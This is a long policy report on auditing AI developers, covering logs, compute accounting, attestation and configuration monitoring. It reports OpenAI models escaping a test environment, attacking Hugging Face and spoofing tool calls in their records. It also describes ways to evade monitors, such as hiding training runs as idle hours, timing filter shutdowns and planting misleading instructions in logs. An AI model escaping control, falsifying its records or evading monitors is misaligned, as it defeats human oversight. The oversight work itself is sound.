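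Getting such records can be difficult even for a state. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the resulting attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper oversight and of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet, but if they are accurate, the state spent months without the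 kind of record that the five checks above would require on the first day.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The company had planned to release it in October, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The decision was presumably expensive, so it is good evidence that internal standards can restrain a developer. It is weaker evidence that the published framework can, since a company can apply a standard that it never published and is free to drop. An inspector would ask for the written pass mark, confirm that it predated the test results, and check whether the models OpenAI released had met it.

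### Should the company write its own rule?

The main argument for these laws is that developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, and that their methods change too quickly for a detailed statute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, adds that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves people unprotected. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management while producing evidence for later laws. The report takes the phrase "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned.

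There is some evidence that compulsory planning works. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied 14 American states that required factories to plan how to reduce their pollution. Plants in those states cut their toxic releases more than plants elsewhere did. Bennear could measure this because factories already had to report their releases in pounds. Nobody has a comparable measure of catastrophic risk from AI, so a weak framework may look fine for years.

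Critics worry that companies will produce paperwork instead of safety. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, found that mining companies' head offices could adopt sound safety systems that had little effect at mines where workers distrusted management. An inspector who read only head-office documents would have missed this, which is a good reason to interview an engineer as well as read the framework. The Midas Project has a more basic complaint, that AI companies are writing the standards others use to grade them.

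That complaint is strongest in California, where a company can lawfully promise very little. The law's "trust" provisions are in place, but most of the "verify" provisions depend on the Attorney General suspecting something first. The law does give him one way to examine a framework's quality. The first of the ten topics a framework must cover is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the frameworks are public, so an inspector can compare them. If four developers promise to test their security each year by trying to steal their own model weights and a fifth makes no such promise, the inspector can ask the fifth which part of its framework addresses that practice.

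## Checking logs and accounting for computing power

Most of the checks described so far depend on records made by the inspected company. Before relying on a record, an inspector has to find out whether anything is missing or altered and whether it matches a source outside the company. She can check computing power in the same way, by comparing the hours of work the company recorded with the hours its chips could have run.

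### What EU law says about logs

AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), a non-binding handbook from Spain's AI supervisor, brings together the three AI Act provisions on the logs of high-risk systems.

| Provision | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
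| Article 26(6) | Deployer (the organization using the system) | The same as Article 19 |

The European Union postponed all three duties, so they apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The meaning of "under its control" can be disputed. If a university uses a scoring system that runs on the supplier's computers, the university can say that the supplier controls the logs, while the supplier may say that it deletes them on the university's instructions. An inspector should ask both parties for the log from the same day and, if neither has it, ask for the contract.

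Under the Act, logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. Its logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. Searches without a match can leave no image, so an inspector may be unable to tell from the log how often the system failed to recognize someone.

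The Act also does not specify the log's format or which clock sets the time. Suppose the university's scoring system has a clock that runs five minutes fast. An admissions officer approves a rejection at 14:03 by the office clock, and the system records sending it at 14:06. The rejection went out at 14:01, before the approval, but the records show the approval first. An inspector can catch this by comparing each machine's clock with a reliable one before reading any entries.

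### The standards in preparation

Two draft standards should settle some of these questions. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the whole set of standards on high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament. The catalog entry for the European logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

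VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, says the international draft calls for logging during normal operation, during automated monitoring and when a person intervenes. For an error, the log should contain its code, its severity, any repeated attempts and the recovery steps. The draft includes a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed one, so inspectors may still find a different format at every company.

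CEN's draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. If the university's system is supposed to test itself for bias every Sunday and misses a week, the missed test is an event. Most logging software records only what happens, so someone has to program it to detect when an expected change hasn't occurred.

The provider decides how much traceability its system needs, but CEN's draft ties that decision to the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. Six months may be too short. An applicant rejected in March might learn in October that the system had misread her grades. By then, the university could lawfully have deleted the log entry.

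The provider chooses which events to log, so the inspector needs the list of events and the reasons for choosing them. AESIA recommends that providers decide whether each risk-reduction measure requires a record and document that decision. If a provider does this, the inspector can look for measures without a record and ask how the provider would know if one of those measures stopped working.

### A log check in order

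Suppose an inspector examines one week of the university's log. She first copies it, in case someone alters the original while she asks questions. Officials from the EU's AI Office may copy and seal records when they inspect systems that the office supervises.

Next, before opening the log, she works out what it should contain. The admissions office received 2,310 complete applications that week, so she expects 2,310 scores. The engineers' change records list three new settings. The system also writes a "still running" entry every minute, which makes 10,080 in a week. If she opened the log first, she would be more likely to accept whatever she found as normal.

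She can then check for gaps by looking for breaks in the serial numbers and for missing "still running" entries, which show when the logging stopped. If 40 of these once-a-minute entries are missing on Wednesday night, she asks whether the whole system was down or only its log. Scores that reached the admissions office during those 40 minutes would show that the system was still running without its log. She should also rule out innocent causes, such as a log in local time that appears to skip an hour when the clocks go forward.

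Testing for alteration is easier if the company prepared for it. In a hash chain, the software calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, from each entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry 4,118 = hash(text of entry 4,118 + fingerprint of entry 4,117)

If someone changes a score in entry 4,117, that entry's fingerprint changes and no longer fits the one stored with entry 4,118. The inspector runs software that recalculates the chain and stops at the first mismatch. However, anyone who controls the log can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, so that the software finds no mismatch. To prevent this, the company can every hour send the latest fingerprint to an outside service, which returns it with a signed timestamp.

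| Safeguard | What it does | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Reveals entries that someone changed, inserted or removed | Recalculate the chain after the change, or cut off the most recent entries |
| Write-once storage | Blocks changes until the retention period ends | Write a false entry in the first place |
| Outside timestamp | Shows that a log with this fingerprint existed at a certain time | Make the change before sending the fingerprint |

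None of these safeguards shows whether an entry is true, so the inspector also has to compare the log with what actually happened. To test whether the log is complete, she picks applicants at random from the admissions office's list and looks for their scores in the log. She can also submit a fictitious application, note the time, and check the log for it afterward.

She then works in the other direction, picking log entries at random and looking for the applications behind them, to test whether the entries are genuine. She needs both tests, because a log missing half its entries would still pass the second if every remaining entry led back to a real application.

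Finally, she compares the totals with a source that the inspected team doesn't control. The company hosting the model charges the university for each score, and its invoice lists 2,402 scores, while the log has 2,310. The other 92 may be engineers' tests, which she can look up in the test records, or they may come from a second copy of the system that nobody connected to the log. A dashboard that took its figures from the log would also show 2,310 scores, so it couldn't reveal the difference.

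### Records of AI agents' work

A log of scores is simpler than a record of what an AI agent did. An agent that writes software may read files, run programs and contact other systems before it submits a code change. The code's history contains the change and the account that submitted it, but usually not the instructions the agent received or the tools it used.

Kainan and Hershman propose recording this information in two stages. While the agent works, software records its instructions, written reasoning, replies and tool use in a session log. Once the change has been made, a signed statement lists the sessions that contributed to it and includes a fingerprint of each session log. A checkpoint can then block any change that lacks a valid statement, so the company notices a missing record before it releases the software rather than during an inspection months later.

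The format requires the names of an accountable owner and the software running the agent. But naming the model and any human reviewers is optional, so a company could produce a valid statement that doesn't show which model wrote the code or whether anyone checked it. A regulator adopting the format should make those fields compulsory. TRACE, another draft that Kainan and Hershman discuss, ties the model's identity to a fingerprint of its tool use but doesn't connect either to the resulting code.

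If the software that runs an agent also records its actions, an agent that interferes with that software may affect its own record. A separate program between the agent and its tools can instead record what passes through. Kainan and Hershman report that after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, an independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An inspector should therefore pick several tool calls from a session log and look for them in the logs of the systems that supposedly received them.

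Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells tools for storing and releasing software. They describe their design but do not report a trial of it. Their format is useful as a list of what to ask for, but nobody yet knows how complete such records would be in a busy company.

### How nuclear plants balance their books

Comparing a log with an invoice is a small version of what nuclear plants do with uranium and plutonium. At the end of each accounting period, the plant's staff calculate:

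unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 130. It should have 490 left. Staff measure 488.6, so 1.4 kilograms are unaccounted for.

The remainder is never exactly zero, even when nobody has taken any material. Scales and chemical analyses have small errors, some material sticks to pipes and filters, and some goes into waste that is hard to measure. The result can even be negative, meaning that the plant measured more plutonium than its records show. An inspector would be suspicious of a plant that reported zero every month, because someone had probably adjusted the figures.

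Inspectors therefore compare the remainder with the error they expect from the measurements. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA puts the expected uncertainty at about 1% of the material handled. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year would have an uncertainty of about 80 kilograms, ten times the eight kilograms the agency treats as significant. An annual balance could not reveal the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb, so the agency asks for more frequent balances and adds seals and cameras.

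Small differences can also accumulate. In 2003 Japan disclosed that a plant at Tokai had 206 kilograms less plutonium than its records showed, about 3% of what it had separated over 25 years. Officials later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms after recalculating how much had gone into waste or decayed. There was no sign of theft, but it had taken decades to establish the size of the gap.

### The same balance for a data center

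*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips do, and a verifier checks the register. The data center then shows that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

The inspector balances the chips first. Opening stock plus deliveries minus removals should equal the number she counts at the end. Chips have serial numbers and don't stick to pipes, so this balance should come to exactly zero. The chip-hours come next. They have no opening or closing stock because nobody can store an unused hour. For a data center with 10,000 chips in a 30-day month:

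| | Chip-hours | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7.2 million | The chip count and the calendar |
| Logged jobs | 6.1 million | The software that assigns jobs to chips |
| Idle and repair | 0.9 million | Power readings and repair records |
| Unexplained | 0.2 million | The remainder |

To judge the remainder, she converts it into training compute. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour:

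(2 × 10^5) × (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a thirty-fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even if the chips ran at peak speed, the total would be only a fourteenth of the threshold. A training run of that size could not have fit in the missing hours in one month.

They still need an explanation. Suppose the figure for logged jobs is accurate to within 0.5%, or 30,500 chip-hours, and the figure for idle and repair time to within 5%, or 45,000. If these are standard errors and are independent of each other, the combined error is:

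√(30,500² + 45,000²) ≈ 54,000 chip-hours

The remainder of 200,000 is nearly four times as large, so measurement error is an unlikely explanation.

A remainder of 60,000 chip-hours would look normal in any one month. But if it recurred every month for a year, it would add up to 720,000, about a tenth of the threshold. Random errors partly cancel out, so the combined error for the year would be only about 190,000. The inspector should therefore keep a running total as well as checking each month.

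A steady remainder may also have an innocent cause that doesn't average out over time. If the average job lasts 24 hours and the log leaves out ten minutes of loading at the start of each, the missing time would account for about 42,000 chip-hours a month. The inspector can time a few jobs herself and correct the balance for loading.

Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a regulator should also add up the remainders of all the sites a company uses. At 0.2 million chip-hours a month, one data center would take almost three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but ten together would take three and a half months.

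### Hours with the wrong label

A company that wanted to hide a training run would probably give a false explanation for its chip-hours, for example by recording them as idle time. If 0.9 million chip-hours were recorded this way, they would be enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors can detect this from power readings. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts when working and 100 watts when idle. If all the supposedly idle chips had been working, they would have used an extra 540 megawatt-hours, about 12% of the electricity the site's chips should have used that month.

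The smaller gap could easily go unnoticed in the same readings. Running chips for the unexplained 0.2 million hours would add less than 3% to the total, and a busy chip's power use can vary by more than that from job to job. Comparing individual racks with the log is more effective, because a rack logged as idle should not be drawing nearly full power at the time.

The company could also record a training job in the log as answering customers' requests. The logged jobs in the example total almost 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than the idle time could conceal. Power readings show that a chip is busy, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would find it hard to use them to identify the kind of work, especially if a government is trying to deceive them.

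They suggest two better methods. A verifier could rerun part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and check whether the result matches the recorded one. Or the data center could limit how much data flows in and out of each group of chips, allowing enough for written answers but too little for training across many groups. Computers that rival states would both trust don't yet exist, though Scher and Thiergart think the data limits would need only minor changes to existing technology.

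The size of the remainder therefore depends on how much the inspector has verified. If she can confirm only 90% of the logged hours, the other 610,000 must be added to the 200,000 unexplained hours. The total is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the original figure. As at a nuclear plant, she can't use the balance to detect a site that nobody declared.

### When a good log doesn't help

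A company can keep a complete log without anyone reading it. At the THORP nuclear reprocessing plant in northern England, a broken pipe leaked about 83,000 liters of dissolved fuel into a sealed chamber before staff confirmed the leak in April 2005. Samples taken from the chamber months earlier had contained uranium, but nobody had followed up on them. Staff searched properly only after a discrepancy appeared in the plant's material accounts.

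An inspector has a legal basis for objecting to unread logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers a separate duty to monitor a high-risk system and suspend its use if it may present a risk. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends asking for a named reviewer, the events that prompt that person to intervene, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The inspector can also ask for the last three alerts and how staff responded, or check when anyone last opened the log.

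Logs can also leave out information that an inspector needs. In one of AESIA's examples, the suggested log for a system that gives insulin to diabetic patients includes the patient's blood glucose before and after each dose. Even a complete, unaltered log of the doses alone could be useless for deciding whether a dose was dangerous. To find such omissions, the inspector picks one past decision and asks the staff to reconstruct it from the log, including the system's version and settings. CEN's draft similarly defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working.

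The more useful a log is, the more it may intrude on people's privacy. AESIA's sample log for a system that recommends promotions contains employees' education, work experience and assessors' comments, and another of its examples contains images of faces. EU data-protection law limits how long organizations may keep such details, and the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months applies unless that law provides otherwise.

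A company can reduce the conflict by replacing names with random codes and giving the key to someone outside the team that runs the system. The inspector then asks for names only in the cases she samples. When the company deletes personal details, it can keep the fingerprints of the entries if it built the hash chain from those fingerprints rather than the full text. Someone could guess a name by calculating the fingerprints of likely names, so the software should add a secret random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, and delete that number along with the personal details.

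The last difficulty is the volume of logs. A chatbot that handles a million requests a day produces about 183 million entries in six months. One person spending ten seconds on each entry would need roughly 290 years of full-time work. Simple software can find missing serial numbers and compare totals, but at this scale, judging whether answers were dangerous takes another AI model.

That model can miss problems, and text in the log may contain instructions meant to mislead it. As with dummy chips, the inspector can plant bad entries to measure how often the model misses them. If it flags 184 out of 200, it catches about 92% of entries like those. She should include some with misleading instructions, and use a model that the inspected company neither built nor configured. People should also read a random sample of the entries the model passed, because the planted ones test only for problems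 that someone has already thought of.

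## Checking that systems are configured as claimed

Logs record what a system did, but many claims are about how its owner has set it up. A company may say that its monitoring filter is on, or that the public is using the same model that passed the safety tests. An inspector who can't examine every machine often has to rely on an attestation, which can mean either a signed statement or a hardware attestation. In a signed statement, a responsible person declares that a fact or setting is as described. It can cover almost anything, but it depends on the signer's knowledge and honesty. A hardware attestation is a chip's cryptographically signed report of the software and settings it has loaded. It is much harder to fake than a signed statement but covers only the files on a particular machine.

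### What stands behind a signature

Officers of American public companies have signed statements about their financial controls since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. With each quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that they have evaluated the controls and that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million for doing so willfully. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also examine the controls.

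Prosecutors can find it hard to prove what an officer knew. At HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. The chief executive denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Many officers now ask the managers below them to sign narrower statements before they sign their own. An inspector can ask for the managers' statements to find out who actually did the checking.

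US defense contractors sign statements about their computer security, which is closer to what an AI inspector needs. They score themselves against the 110 requirements in a NIST standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it doesn't meet, so the score can fall as low as −203.

Since November 2025, the Defense Department has been phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which also requires an "affirming official" at the contractor to declare each year that its systems comply. The declaration, reproduced in Smithers' *What the SPRS CMMC Affirmation Says*, warns of criminal prosecution for false statements and civil liability under the False Claims Act. That act lets the government recover three times its losses and lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf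 and keep part of the money. The Justice Department settled seven cybersecurity fraud cases in 2025, according to Chopra (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. In one, a company had to answer for violations that a contractor committed before the company bought it.

### What happened when someone checked

Some of the scores were far off. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. It corrected the figure eleven months later, three months after it received a subpoena. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* gives these dates, which the company admitted. MORSECORP later paid $4.6 million to settle the case, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

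DefenseScoop (2026) reported that LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 in 2024. The company paid $507,144, but the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* states that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

Broader audits suggest that the problems underlying the two settlements were widespread, though neither the audits nor the settlements show how common false scores are. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General issued five reports between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' inconsistent security. In one audit, the office found four contractors that left unused accounts open and five that didn't use automated controls to restrict removable media such as USB drives. It blamed the department's contracting officers, who had not verified whether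 contractors complied.

A survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, found that their average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Some of the improvement may be real, but only 63% of contractors said they used multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Contractors also still struggled to produce the evidence their executives need before signing.

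The Pentagon had planned to require certificates from outside assessors for more contracts from 10 November 2026, but in July it suspended that step because of the cost to small businesses. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts that cost at more than $7 billion. Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026) reports that the self-assessments continue. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes to the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

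The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors, argues that the department already has evidence that self-assessment doesn't work, even when backed by the False Claims Act. The organization has an interest in outside certification, but the record above supports its criticism. Outside assessors may not solve the problem, however. DoD OIG found that the department had no process for verifying that The Cyber AB authorized only assessors who met all the requirements.

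The liability is still useful, because it gives an honest official a reason to check before signing and an angry employee a reason to report a lie. But, like a promise in a safety framework, the statement has to be specific enough for an inspector to show that it is false. An AI regulator could ask a company's head of engineering to sign something like this:

> At 09:00 on 1 March, the monitoring filter was enabled with a blocking threshold of 0.7 on all 1,000 servers in the attached list. I relied on settings that the security team exported that morning. I know of no other system that serves this model to customers.

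An inspector can test the first sentence by reading the settings, and the second by asking for the export.

### How a chip reports what it has loaded

Hardware attestation relies on a protected area in a processor, often called an enclave or a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outsider can find out what software is running in the enclave.

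| Step | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for it | Producing a fake report on an ordinary computer |
| Measurement | As the machine starts, each piece of software takes the fingerprint of the next one before handing over control | Replacing a piece of software without leaving a trace |
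| Fresh random number | The inspector sends a number that nobody could have predicted, and the report has to contain it | Replaying a report from last month, when the settings were right |
| Connection key | The enclave creates a new key at startup and includes the public half in the report | Showing the report of a compliant machine while the inspector is connected to another |
| Signature | The chip signs the fingerprints, the random number and the connection key together | Editing the report afterward |
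| Comparison | The inspector's software compares the fingerprints with the reference values and rejects outdated firmware | Running the wrong software on a genuine chip |

The inspector compares the fingerprint in the report with an approved one, called the reference value. Without a reference value, she knows only that the machine is running some fixed software. The best way to obtain one is a "reproducible build", in which anyone can compile the public source code and get exactly the same file, with the same fingerprint. The inspector can then build it herself or ask someone she trusts to do so. If the company gives her the reference value instead, a match shows only that the machine is running what the company said it would run.

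Even with reproducible builds, the inspector has to trust Intel or AMD for the lowest layers of software, which are closed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects more broadly that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware. It also points out that attestation depends on particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, two of the main alternatives to Nvidia's. Physical attacks have defeated some of this protected hardware, so an inspector may also need seals and cameras to show that nobody has opened the machines.

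### Is the public using the model that passed the tests?

Suppose a company serves the example model, with its 800-gigabyte weights file, on 1,000 servers. It claims that this is the model an outside evaluator tested, and that a monitoring filter checks every request. The filter is a smaller model that rates the danger of each request from 0 to 1, and the company blocks any request rated above 0.7.

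*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give inspectors the link they need between the tested model and the one customers use. The evaluator runs the test inside an enclave, which produces a signed record of the result and the fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the test questions. The company publishes this record in a public log. When a server later loads the model for customers, software inside the server's enclave compares the weights with the published fingerprint and stops if they differ.

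*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the chip's basic measurement covers only the initial code and configuration, and that a server usually loads the weights afterward. The loading program must therefore fingerprint the weights, the filter and the settings file, and add those fingerprints to the report. The inspector should ask which files the report covers before she looks at any values. If it covers only the loading program, the company could load a different model without changing the fingerprint.

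She then sends a new random number to each server. Suppose 997 reports match all the reference values, two show last month's version of the filter, and one server doesn't respond. She looks up whether those three servers handled customer requests that day. If the two with the old filter did, the company's claim was false for those requests, even if the cause was a failed update. The server that didn't respond may be under repair, and she can check this in the repair records.

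The inspector can verify every report rather than a sample. In a trial described below, verifying one report took about five milliseconds, so 1,000 would take about five seconds. If she examined the servers by hand, she would have to check 258 of 1,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten bad ones.

| Question | What the report shows | What else the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
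| Did these servers load the tested weights? | Yes, if the fingerprints match | Check that the test record has the same fingerprint |
| Did they load the filter with the approved settings? | Yes, if the report covers both files | Send a harmless request that the filter should block |
| Does the filter catch dangerous requests? | Nothing | Test it with new questions and count the misses |
| Do all customers reach these servers? | Nothing | Compare the requests customers paid for with the servers' totals |
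| Was the reference value right? | Nothing | Ask who approved it, when, and after which tests |

The fourth question is the hardest because servers the company hasn't declared produce no reports to check. Schnabl and colleagues' design helps by attaching a signed record to each reply, linking it to the prompt, the model and the test result. An inspector using an ordinary customer account can check her own conversations, and a reply without a valid record may have come from somewhere else. But the company could still run a separate service for a customer who never asks for records. Because chips can't show that no other system exists, the last sentence of the signed statement above has an official say so and accept liability if she is lying.

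An inspector can also overlook a bad reference value. Suppose an engineer raises the filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.99 to reduce complaints, and a manager approves the new settings file along with forty routine updates. Every server would then match the approved file, and the filter would be on, but it would block almost nothing. The inspector can catch this by reading the approved file and comparing it with the version used in the safety test.

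Companies often compress a model before serving it, which makes it cheaper to run but changes its fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave can produce a signed record that one file is a compressed version of another, and *PAL*M* (2026) extends this kind of record to other operations, such as fine-tuning. The record shows where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves the same way as the original, so the safest rule is to test the version customers use.

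### What the prototypes cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their audit on a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors and could hold only a compressed version of the model. Running it there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. It was also about 110 times slower, at 1.84 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes.

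Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors. The same compressed model cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave, so the enclave roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on suitable graphics chips might cost about five times the normal amount. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. An inspector shouldn't assume that a result for one model applies to the other.

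*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second prototype, which proves that a reply passed through a particular safety filter. The researchers tried to cheat it by changing a line of the filter's code (10 attempts), altering the signed report (100) and altering the reply (100), and every attempt failed verification. Using the enclave made the filter and the replies 25% to 38% slower. The machine cost only 19 cents per hour, but this was 18.5 times as much as without the enclave, mainly because it needed more memory.

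The same trial shows that a filter can run and still work poorly. The content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A developer could also study the public filter code and find ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety. The enclave also contained only the program that called the filter, while the filter model ran on an outside company's servers. The report therefore showed that the program had requested a rating, but an inspector would have to trust the outside company to have used the right model.

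*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes the most advanced trial, in which evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model with secret weights, inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and the enclave was meant to stop Google from seeing their questions. A 2024 pilot had used five questions and GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

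Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the new trial. They could not replace all of Google's proprietary code with open libraries, so the evaluators could not inspect everything that ran. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds exactly, because the builds require private keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing. They accepted this for a pilot, but an inspector looking for deception would want someone else to verify the report.

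The paper's figure of less than 5% for the extra computing overhead comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia, not from the pilot. In the pilot, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. A regulator could reduce that work by agreeing on standard contracts and approved software in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement on private evaluations with OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the pilot's software (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

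Size is another obstacle, because the H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for a tenth of the example model's weights. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) judges that attestation on AI chips still needs research before regulators can rely on it, and that for now it suits small, well-defined checks better than large training runs.

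A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a reply would remove the need to trust a chip vendor, but creating one is slow. *FlashProve-Next* reports that an earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to create a proof as the model took to read the prompt. Such systems also prove the result of a simplified version of the model, so an honest company can't produce a proof if the real model's answer differs from the simplified version's.

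### What changes between inspections

An inspection shows what the settings are on one day, but they can change the next. Engineers call this configuration drift. Someone may switch off the filter during an outage and forget to turn it back on, or an update may restore the default settings. If 1% of the servers that are still correctly configured lose the right setting each month and nobody notices, about 59 of the original 1,000 will be wrong after six months.

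Yet contractors often have to make promises about the whole period. Even subcontractors in the Pentagon's program must affirm "continuous compliance" (Federal Register, 2025). An official can't know this from a single reading on the day she signs. An inspector can test the claim by picking random dates from the past year and asking for the settings on each. If the filter was off for 30 days, checking five dates gives her only about a 35% chance of catching it, while checking 35 gives her 95%. The larger check takes little extra work if the company saves its settings automatically every day.

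A settings file can also differ from the settings the program is using. Many programs read the file only when they start. If an engineer changes a filter's setting from "off" to "on" before a visit but doesn't restart the program, the file looks right but the filter stays off. The inspector should check the current setting in the running program as well as reading the file. A hardware attestation can be out of date in a similar way if it covers only what the machine loaded at startup.

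One remedy is to repeat the check while the system runs. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a method for models on phones and other consumer devices. The developer hides a watermark in the model. Protected software regularly checks a few randomly chosen layers for it and blocks the model if the watermark is incomplete. This method can detect a swapped model but not a change to the filter's threshold.

The usual remedy for settings is continuous monitoring. A program reads the settings on every server, perhaps every 15 minutes, and alerts staff if any differ from the approved ones. But if someone switches off the filter for five minutes at a random time, the program has only a one-in-three chance of detecting it, and someone who knows the schedule can avoid detection altogether. The company can make the timing of the readings less predictable and log every change as it happens, so that even short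 interruptions are recorded.

Frequent readings also produce false alarms. With 1,000 servers each read 96 times a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 would cause almost ten false alarms daily. Staff may start closing them unread, so when the inspector reviews past alerts, she should also look at how long each one stayed open.

The monitor compares each server with an approved value, so anyone who can change both the server and the value can hide a change. The company should give these two permissions to different people, and the inspector can check whether any name appears on both account lists. She should also compare the monitor's list of servers with purchase records or cloud invoices, since engineers may have added machines without connecting them to the monitor.

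Drift can also come from a supplier. If a company rents its filter through an API, the supplier can change the model even when the company changes none of its own settings. Marino and Lane say that automated compliance checks need verifiable information from outside suppliers, but that verifying this information remotely is still an open problem. Until it is solved, the company can send the supplier the same 500 test requests every day and investigate if the ratings change. These tests will miss changes that affect only other requests, so the company should add new ones regularly.

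Finally, the monitor may have stopped working. To find out, the inspector can have an engineer switch off the filter on one server that isn't handling customer requests, without warning the staff who watch for alerts. The monitor takes a reading every 15 minutes, so an alert should appear within that time. If none appears, she can't treat the lack of earlier alerts as evidence that the filter stayed on.

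## Inspecting a data center in person

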